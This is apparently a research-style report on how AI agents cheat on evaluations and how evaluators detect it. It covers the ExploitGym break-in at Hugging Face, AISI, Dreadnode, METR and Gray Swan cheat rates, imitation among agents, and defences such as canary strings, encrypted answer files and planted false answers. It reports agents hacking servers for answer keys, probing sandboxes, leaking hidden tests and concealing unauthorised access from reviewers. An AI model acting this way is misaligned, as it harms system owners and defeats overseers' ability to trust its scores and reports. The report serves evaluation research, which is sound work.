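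Such a dataset could contain a solution or show how the scorer had treated one. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". The search for answers therefore helped start the attack, but the check that agents expected better explains why hundreds of them joined when they could already produce the flags. Even if METR's 30% held for all 700 participants, about 210 would have been mainly after solutions or records.

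### The check that did not exist

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the flag. According to METR, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out at the start. OpenAI states that nothing the agents did afterwards improved their score. Early on 12 July, many of the runs stopped abruptly, probably because an outside process ended them, so those agents may never have submitted an answer.

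A scorer that checked only the flag would have given full marks to an agent that copied the flag and stopped, and the result would have looked like a successful attack. The second check would have been a sensible defence, but the agents expected it and so had a reason to keep looking for ways around it. An evaluator who adds such a check also needs to stop the agent from tampering with the scorer or the transcript.

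Nobody had restricted how Claude Opus 4.6 could search when it decrypted BrowseComp's answers, but the ExploitGym agents had a written rule, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them explained why it carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found in its scan that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

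### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be attacked through the intended vulnerability. That is more than 198, so either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's scorer, which checked only the flag, had accepted some flags that agents obtained without using that vulnerability.

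An agent that cannot finish its task also has more time to look for alternatives. To measure the most its agents could do, OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. The effects of difficulty and running time are hard to separate here, because an agent that solves its task stops early. Opus 4.6 behaved similarly on BrowseComp, where it began looking for the benchmark only after hundreds of failed searches.

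Agents given an unsolvable task did not always behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000 and they were spread evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved task, and at most about a quarter of those joined the message board. Some of the others may have cheated on their own or never found the board.

Training probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. When the company reviewed earlier training, it found an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

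Some of the training tasks had been impossible too. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it, which started the first message board. The model therefore had some practice at getting around blocked tasks before July, although OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened that month.

The test set-up also mattered. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the safeguards of its public products. When it later tested models with the harness and standing instructions used in those products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

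### OpenAI's November follow-up

On 10 November, OpenAI published a further report on five agents that had broken into its research systems on 19 July. The Chinese-language article *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (字母榜, 2026) describes the findings. The agents ran on research models from OpenAI's Astra series and were also taking ExploitGym. When their target programs stopped responding, the agents looked for a way to continue.

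The agents used messages, code and login details that earlier agents had left behind. Some repaired their broken targets and returned to the task, some changed the test's settings, and some read the scoring code. Reading the scoring code might count as answer access if the code contained the flag or a way to produce it, but repairing a target does not.

One agent recognised that it had gone beyond the permitted scope but concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Another considered that a human reviewer might object to its method, then reasoned that the scoring was automatic. A third concluded that its final answer needn't mention the unauthorised access because the goal was only to get the flag. Neither the second nor the third agent disclosed what it had done.

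The five were among 17,960 agents in two rounds of testing, or about 3 in 10,000. That is a much smaller share than took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found no collaboration on a similar scale. But the figure counts only agents that gained the highest level of access, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

The same article describes a clearer attempt to get an answer key. In March 2026, an OpenAI research model taking a coding test obtained the inputs of 636 hidden tests and then searched for the expected outputs. It broke into another internal machine during the search but never found the outputs.

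### Similar incidents at AISI and Anthropic

The UK's AISI also gave models a security task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists 19 instances in which AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks. An unsolvable task resembles the ones that started the ExploitGym incident. But an attempted attack on another system is a search for an answer key only if the agent expects to find one there, and the number of attempts alone can't establish that.

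Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

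These models appear to have been attempting the exercise itself, against systems they mistook for its targets. There is no sign that they were looking for an answer key. Their successes would still be poor evidence of how well they could do the intended task, because they attacked the wrong systems.

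## How often models do this and what changes the rate

The Hugging Face incident shows how far agents may go to get a test's answers or scoring rules, but not how often models cheat on ordinary runs. To measure that, an evaluator has to run many tasks and decide what to count. Some evaluators report cheat propensity, the share of all runs in which the model tried to cheat, whether or not the attempt worked. They report it alongside the pass rate and the solve rate, which leaves out passes that involved cheating.

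### AISI's hacking exercises

In July 2026, the UK's AISI published figures on how often five models tried to cheat on its hacking exercises without being prompted to. A language model read the transcripts and flagged runs in which the agent broke a task's rules or went outside its scope to take a shortcut. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

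GPT-5.4's rate, based on 475 runs, has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, or more if the runs repeat the same few tasks. If the other models had about as many runs, the gap between the top and bottom of the list is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

AISI treats all five rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. The rates include attacks on computers outside the exercise as well as attempts to get answers, such as searching the web for solutions or trying to make the test software leak one.

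### Dreadnode's count of clean and cheated passes

In the same month, Dreadnode, a company that tests AI agents on security work, found far more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The agents could use a command line, search the web and open pages. The first prompt had no rule about cheating, the second prohibited it, and the third also threatened failure for cheating.

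| Prompt | Runs | Passes | Cheated passes | Pass rate | Solve rate | Cheat propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 506 | 210 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard rule | 483 | 204 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe rule | 506 | 185 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

(The second row has fewer runs because Grok 4.20 kept stopping without doing anything under that prompt, and the researchers left it out.)

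Without a rule, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the 41.5% pass rate to a solve rate of 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating and conclude that cheating inflated some scores up to five times. Their most extreme case is GPT-5.4, where only two of ten passes were clean.

That conclusion is too strong, because the study counts any pass with a sign of cheating in the transcript as a "cheated pass". It classifies web searches by intent, so a model that searched for a walkthrough, found nothing useful and then solved the task would still count as having cheated. Even a model that found the walkthrough might have solved the task without it.

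Results under the other two prompts indicate roughly how much the models could do honestly. Under each prompt, the models had 174 clean passes, 42 more than without a rule. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine under the standard rule and seven under the severe one, so its ten original passes overstated its ability by less than the two clean ones suggest. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean and eleven cheated passes without a rule, but 20 clean and no cheated passes under the standard rule. Across all 22 models, the pass rate without a rule was about 7 points above the solve rate under the severe rule. This is probably a better estimate of the inflation than 15 points, though the severe wording might have led models to avoid some legitimate steps.

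The solve rate is still worth reporting as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the system cards and technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate hacking ability, but none reports checking those results for cheating. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated" because the pass rate was near 100%. In the later card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated runs from the coding scores but did not apply the same check to the hacking scores.

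### Why figures for one benchmark run from 0.3% to 37.1%

Before Dreadnode's study, published estimates suggested that cheating on Cybench was rare. CAISI had found it in about 0.3% of its logs. Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) in an audit known as the Meerkat study. These percentages have different denominators, so neither is directly comparable to Dreadnode's 37.1%.

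| Figure | Cases counted | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 0.3% | Successful cheating that a person had confirmed | All runs |
| Meerkat, 3.4% | Successes that relied on public write-ups or overwritten tests | Successful runs |
| Dreadnode, 15.4% | Passes with a sign of cheating | All runs |
| Dreadnode, 33.0% | Attempts, successful or not | All runs |
| Dreadnode, 37.1% | Passes with a sign of cheating | Successful runs |

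The 15.4% rate (78 cheated passes in 506 runs) is the most comparable to CAISI's figure and is about fifty times as high. The gap between Meerkat and Dreadnode, which both report a share of successful runs, is about elevenfold. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute their higher rates partly to counting failed attempts. The 33.0% does include failed attempts, but the 37.1% includes only passes, so something else must account for most of the difference.

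Web access may help explain why Dreadnode's results differ from those of other evaluators. Of the 167 runs in which Dreadnode's agents attempted to cheat without a rule against it, 161 involved a web search. Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool, whereas CAISI's agents reached the internet through their coding tools. Dreadnode also tested different, mostly newer models. Other evaluators' standard prompts may also have included a rule against cheating, which Dreadnode deliberately left out of its first condition.

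Dreadnode also made its search more thorough after its researchers read several hundred transcripts and noticed that their language-model judge missed cheating in those with more than 100 messages. In one kind of miss, the agent had searched, around step 200, for files containing the flag. The average transcript in the study had about 111 messages, so this was a serious weakness, and the team added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and a human review. NIST warns of the same problem in CAISI's figures, which come from old runs collected for other purposes. It describes the results as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

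The definition of cheating matters too. Without a rule, Dreadnode's agents were free to use all their tools, including web search. A search for the walkthrough spoils the measurement, so CAISI's definition covers it, but under AISI's it would have to be outside the scope of the task. AISI's own exercises had explicit rules, so the fairest comparison is with Dreadnode's second and third prompts. Three models took part in both studies:

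| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard rule | Dreadnode, severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

Each Dreadnode percentage here comes from only 23 runs, so one run changes it by 4.3 points. Even so, the two studies' results are much closer when the agents have a rule to follow.

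### What a written rule changes

Dreadnode's standard rule required the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and included the line "Do not search the internet for the flag or solution." The severe rule included a list of prohibited actions, a notice that the evaluation was monitored, and a threat of automatic failure even if the flag was correct. Cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 18.6% under the standard rule and to 8.5% under the severe one.

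A rule is easy to add, and the effect is too large to be due to chance. But the severe prompt combined a list, a threat and a mention of monitoring, so the study can't show which of them caused the effect. A model that holds back because it thinks it is being watched could behave differently when it sees no sign of monitoring.

Some models cheated more often with a rule than without one. Gemini 3 Flash cheated on 7 tasks without a rule, 16 under the standard rule, and none under the severe rule. The full paper doesn't support the claim, made in a shorter version on Dreadnode's website (Kouremetis, 2026), that the prompts backfired for four models. To measure chance variation, the researchers looked at tasks on which a model hadn't cheated under either of two prompts, and found that the outcome still changed 18.9% of the time. They therefore advise against interpreting a difference of four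 tasks or fewer for a single model. Gemini 3 Flash's increase is larger than that, but it coincided with unusually long sessions and isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The claim that rules push models from one kind of cheating to another is more plausible, though not firmly established. Between the first and third prompts, runs with cheating by web search fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent probed its own sandbox for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed the sandbox only after they had been warned. They account for at least seven of the 20 runs, so the other models' total fell from 15 to at most 13, and some of the apparent shift may be ordinary variation.

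A model given a list of prohibited actions may still cheat in ways the list omits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* varies how much the prompt reveals about a planted shortcut, to test whether a warning also works against tricks the prompt does not mention.

In seven runs under the severe rule, a model explicitly referred to the rule and then broke it. This happened in one run under the standard rule. Misunderstanding can't explain these cases, but the seven are a small part of the roughly 43 runs under the severe rule in which a model tried to cheat.

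In ImpossibleBench, a separate study of coding tasks, stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. How much such instructions help evidently depends a great deal on the model and the task.

### Capability, training and the kind of task

Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found that more capable models cheat more. AISI tested five models, too few to rule out a moderate trend, so Dreadnode's 22 are better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model in Dreadnode's study that never cheated, but it also passed no tasks when given no rule and only one in each of the other conditions, so its lack of cheating is weak evidence of restraint.

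AISI infers that a model's training, including its alignment training, has a large influence on how often it games tests. This fits the differences between models, but neither study varied the training to test it. Developers who saw the behavior increase during training, as OpenAI did in one of its runs, provide more direct evidence. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to what a grader prefers than to what the user or developer wants.

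The ranking of companies depends on the test. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, Anthropic's six models averaged the highest propensity of any company, at 44.2%, compared with 33.3% for OpenAI's three. Under the severe rule, Anthropic's average was 6.5% and OpenAI's was 8.7%. In AISI's exercises, which had rules throughout, both Claude models cheated less than all three OpenAI models. One explanation that fits both studies is that Claude models readily look up answers when no rule forbids it but respond strongly to an explicit prohibition.

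The kind of task can matter more than the model. METR's 2025 study of reward hacking found it in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research-engineering tasks. Agents can often see how the scorer works in research-engineering tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Agents that see other agents cheat

A model that works in a team can pick up cheating from its teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks were programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that correct code fails. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass was therefore gaming the grader, but it had not obtained a hidden answer. The experiments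 show how readily a prohibited shortcut spreads, not how often agents seek answer keys.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

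When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In one experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing teammates' cheats, even though an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats.

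Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, and that they also learn from the record a method that passes the test. The experiments support both explanations, since agents copied accepted cheats most often but also copied many rejected ones. Both factors were present among the ExploitGym agents, which shared a way of producing the flags. In at least one case, an agent justified continuing by citing what its peers were doing.

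Seeing others fail increased cheating on its own. When six honest teammates' code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Team size alone made almost no difference. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. In smaller tests, cheating persisted longer. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect seems to stay within the conversation.

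A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating most when it came early. Among agents that read the warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

These rates come from one type of task, mostly one model, and mostly cheats the experimenter planted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't settle which company's models are less susceptible.

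### How scoring rules changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

When an evaluator detects cheating, the model's score still depends on how the evaluator counts those runs. This choice had a very large effect on the score in METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

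According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
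| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If β is 0.4 and a model succeeds on 75% of 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 250 hours, far beyond any task in the test. Reclassifying a handful of runs could lower that success rate to 60%, which would reduce the horizon to 44 hours.

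Each of the three treatments can skew the estimate. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with ability it may not have. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and the lowest estimate fits that judgment best.

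Some of this cheating clearly involved accessing answers. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, but in AISI's exercises GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can also influence these rates.

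### Figures from December 2026

The newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

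The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but the order of models ranked next to each other is unreliable because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These rates measure cheating in general, so they can't be read as rates of answer access. Gray Swan tests ordinary tasks, and its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A model could do well on such tasks and still look up a published flag.

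A very low rate may also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too.

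## Canary strings and encrypted answer files

Canary strings date from before models could look up answers during a test, when evaluators worried mainly that the answers were already in the training data. A benchmark's makers put a unique random string in every test file and ask AI developers to remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can later produce the string, its training data probably included at least one such document.

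Canary strings are named after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Carlini, Liu and colleagues used the name in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) for random sequences that they inserted into training data to measure how much a model memorises. They were concerned about privacy, since a model trained on emails might repeat somebody's credit card number. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks published in 2022, used the idea to protect a benchmark. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that each BIG-bench task contains the canary string.

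Many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's canary string in their own, according to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. A developer who filters for the original string therefore removes those benchmarks too, even without having heard of them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, has a canary in both its public and its unpublished tasks. The canary would help to identify the unpublished tasks if they leaked.

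### Why a match is not luck

BIG-bench's canary is a GUID, or globally unique identifier, which has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. Version 4, the standard random kind, fixes six of those bits and leaves 122 random, which allows 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, different strings. A model that made a trillion random guesses would have a chance of about 2 in 10²⁵ of finding the right one.

A model that produces the whole string must therefore have seen it. To be sure the model saw it in training, the tester has to keep the string out of the prompt and turn off web search, because a chatbot with a search tool can look it up.

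### Measuring partial memorisation

Asking for the string gives only a yes or a no. Carlini and colleagues developed a graded measure called exposure, which compares how likely the model finds the true string with how likely it finds the other strings that could have been chosen instead:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the true string)

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the most likely string has rank 1, so the maximum exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9.

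| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

A number the model has never seen is equally likely to have any rank, so its median exposure is 1. The inserted number ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

However, the model wouldn't have produced the number by always choosing the most likely next character, because it favoured 0 as the first digit and the true number begins with 2. A model can therefore have memorised a canary and still fail to repeat it when asked. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares likelihoods because they can reveal slight memorisation that never appears in the model's replies.

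A tester can check whether a model has seen a canary by comparing the probability it assigns to the true GUID with those it assigns to a random sample of others, since ranking all 2¹²² possible GUIDs is infeasible. If the sample contains 999 other GUIDs, a canary the model has never seen has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most likely. Outsiders often can't get these probabilities for a closed model.

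### What a match or a missing match proves

A match is good evidence that the training data included a document containing the string, but that document may not have been a test file. BIG-bench's canary also appears in other benchmarks and in blog posts about AI evaluation, so a match doesn't identify which test leaked, if any did.

A model's ability to reproduce the canary string also does not show that it learned any answers. The same string is in every BIG-bench task and in many other places, while a particular question may occur only once or twice, so the model has had far more chances to memorise the string than any one answer. Evaluators have to measure separately whether the score rose. A match is also not evidence about the model's conduct, because developers choose the training data.

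A missing match proves even less, because people who copy questions into a new file can leave the canary behind, and people who paraphrase or translate them have no reason to include it. For example, GPQA questions entered Soofi S's training data in reworded form, so a canary in GPQA's files would probably not have been copied with them.

The model may also have seen the string too rarely to remember it. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries into the training data of Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences were not measurably memorised, and even 10,000 copies gave an exposure (their measure of memorisation) of only 10. But a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary that appeared four times. Memorisation thus depends heavily on the amount of other data,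 though these specific numbers don't carry over to today's much larger models.

Training settings also affect how strongly a model memorises a canary. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to almost the same accuracy, but the models memorised a canary to very different degrees. A developer could also train a model not to repeat the string, and asking the model about it might then produce a false denial. A tester with access to the model's probabilities could still detect the memorisation with a likelihood test.

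### Models that reproduced the BIG-bench canary

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced the BIG-bench canary. The evidence of a leak is strongest for GPT-4, because OpenAI checked the training data itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into the training set, so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its published results.

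According to the blog post, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter out documents with canaries and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. This explains why Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the string, so the match is not evidence of a faulty filter.

The post's author considers Google's approach weaker than canary filtering, because Google can overlook benchmarks it didn't think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not a canary is present. The commenter would use both methods. This seems sensible, because matching the questions catches copies that have lost their canary, and a canary filter catches benchmarks the developer has never heard of.

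Claude Opus 4.5's case is harder to explain. In the model's system card, Anthropic writes that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation. It also dropped documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, or that had more than 40% of their 20-token sequences in common with one. Anthropic acknowledges that differences in formatting let some test documents through. For example, an exact search could have missed a canary that was split across two lines, and the model could still have learned it, though this is a guess.

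The system card also describes a leak that a canary test would probably have missed. On a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5's working led to the fraction 27903/32768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would be 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models in the training data, and it asks people to attach canaries to model responses as well as to tests.

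About 150,000 published transcripts from one of Anthropic's safety experiments got into the training data of Claude Opus 4, and an early version of the model began to refer to Jones Foods, a company invented for the experiment. Anthropic could no longer rely on related tests for that model. It began putting canaries in the transcripts it publishes, though canaries can't remove copies others have already collected.

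These safeguards all depend on developers' cooperation. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries work only if developers know about and act on them. They do not stop a developer who wants the test data to raise a score.

### Why canaries do not stop an agent

Developers use canary strings to filter documents out of training data. The strings don't restrict access during a test, so a search engine will still return a page that contains one, and a command line will still print a file that does.

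The string can also help an agent find the benchmark. Because it is unique, a web search for it can lead to copies of the benchmark and to pages that discuss it. As flyingpenguin pointed out, BrowseComp's canary was also the password to the answers. Evaluators can use the string too, by having the harness reject any page or file that contains it. This is easy to do, but it stops only copies that still have the string.

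Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, propose a different kind of canary, used during a run. The evaluator hides random values in parts of the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to look at, such as where the solutions are stored. If an agent repeats one of these values, it has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that its score must not be trusted.

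If the evaluator creates a new canary string for each run, a match can't come from training. BIG-bench's canary is permanent, so a match could come from either training or the run itself. A match still wouldn't prove intent, since an agent might print the string by accident during a broad search of the files. The method can also miss real cases, because an agent that copies a solution has no reason to repeat a meaningless string stored next to it. Checking the agent's tool results for the string, as well as its answer, would catch more of these cases.

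### Encrypted files and restricted downloads

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues recommend encrypting test files and publishing the key alongside them (*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, 2023). A password-protected zip file is enough, because the aim is only to stop automatic crawlers. They warn against compressing or scrambling files without a password, because some crawlers undo that automatically. They also suggest a licence that forbids sharing altered versions, including decrypted copies.

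Their proposal assumes that everyone involved wants clean test data and that the danger comes from indiscriminate crawling. That was sensible in 2023, but an agent can use a published key too, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. Keeping the key off the internet would prevent this, but the benchmark's makers would then have to give it to each evaluator privately, and any of them could leak the answers.

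Encryption also can't protect a question once the evaluator sends it to a model. A company that receives test questions through its online service may train later models on them, so Jacovi and colleagues recommend refusing to test models whose providers won't promise to exclude the data from training.

Restricted downloads, which require a login or the owner's approval, keep out crawlers and most agents. But Jacovi and colleagues noted that they don't stop an approved user from uploading the files somewhere less secure, as later happened with Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* calls for data-use agreements that explicitly prohibit such uploads. An agreement would give a benchmark's makers grounds to demand a copy's removal, but the answers would stay exposed until someone found it. A login requirement can also lead a determined agent to look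 for a way past it, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Restricting access to solutions can also hinder evaluators. CAISI found that models reviewing transcripts spotted unintended solutions better when they had the official write-up for comparison. It therefore suggests that benchmark makers share write-ups only on request, or make them harder for programs to collect, instead of withholding them altogether. Angulo and colleagues argue that whatever the makers restrict, the publisher of a score is best placed to disclose whether the agent found answers during the run.

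### Planted false answers

An evaluator can also leave a wrong answer where only an agent looking for the answer key would find it. If the agent submits that answer, it probably copied it. This evidence is stronger when an honest mistake is less likely to produce the same answer. An agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random five-digit code, so one match is nearly conclusive.

Multiple-choice tests need many more planted answers. Suppose a model working honestly gets 20% of four-option questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. It will pick the planted answer on about 7 questions in 100. A single match is not evidence of copying, but 30 matches in 100 would be very hard to explain any other way.

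*WebForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, includes something similar. In a task about booking a wedding venue, an agent that chooses the wrong date receives a false confirmation code. The code has the same format as the real one, so the agent can't tell from its appearance that anything is wrong. A false code shows that the agent made a mistake, but not necessarily that it copied, since an agent can receive one without opening the answer file.

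WebForge stores both kinds of code in Base64, which it describes as encryption. Base64 is an encoding with no key. It always turns "cat" into "Y2F0", and an agent with a command line can reverse this in one step. In WebForge's example, the file also labels the correct values "ground_truth" and the false ones "deceptive_codes", so an agent that opened it would know which to submit. To expose copying, an evaluator would have to put the false answer under the real one's label and keep the real one somewhere the agent can't reach.

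Planted answers mainly catch agents that copy without checking. Opus 4.6 checked one of the BrowseComp answers it decrypted, and a false answer might well have failed that check. In a web-research task, an honest agent could find a planted answer on an ordinary page and reasonably treat it as evidence, so the evaluator should put it only in files that nobody needs for the task. If a false answer key is on a public site, other evaluators may also download it and grade with it. A public warning would prevent that, but agents could read the warning too.

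## Comparing scores when the answers are out of reach

Canaries and planted answers can show that a file leaked or an agent copied, but not how much the answers raised the score. To estimate that, an evaluator can test the same ability twice, once where the model might have the answers and once where it can't, and compare the scores.

| Second measurement | What it takes away | What else may change |
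|---|---|---|
| Private held-out questions | Memorised and published answers | Difficulty |
| Questions written after the model's release | Memorised answers | Difficulty, and how much the model knows about the subject |
| Rewritten questions | Answers tied to the old version | Difficulty |
| Rerun without the internet or later code history | Answers the agent could look up | Access to legitimate sources |
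| Tasks that no honest solution can pass | Every honest way to score | What the model thinks its instructions require |

The gap between the two scores usually reflects the changes in the last column as well as the effect of having the answers.

### The gap and its margin of error

Let p₁ be the score when the answers may be within reach and p₂ the score when they aren't. As in Shao and colleagues' measure of distortion, the gap is G = p₁ − p₂. If the two tests consist of different questions, n₁ in the first and n₂ in the second, the standard error of the gap is

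SE(G) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

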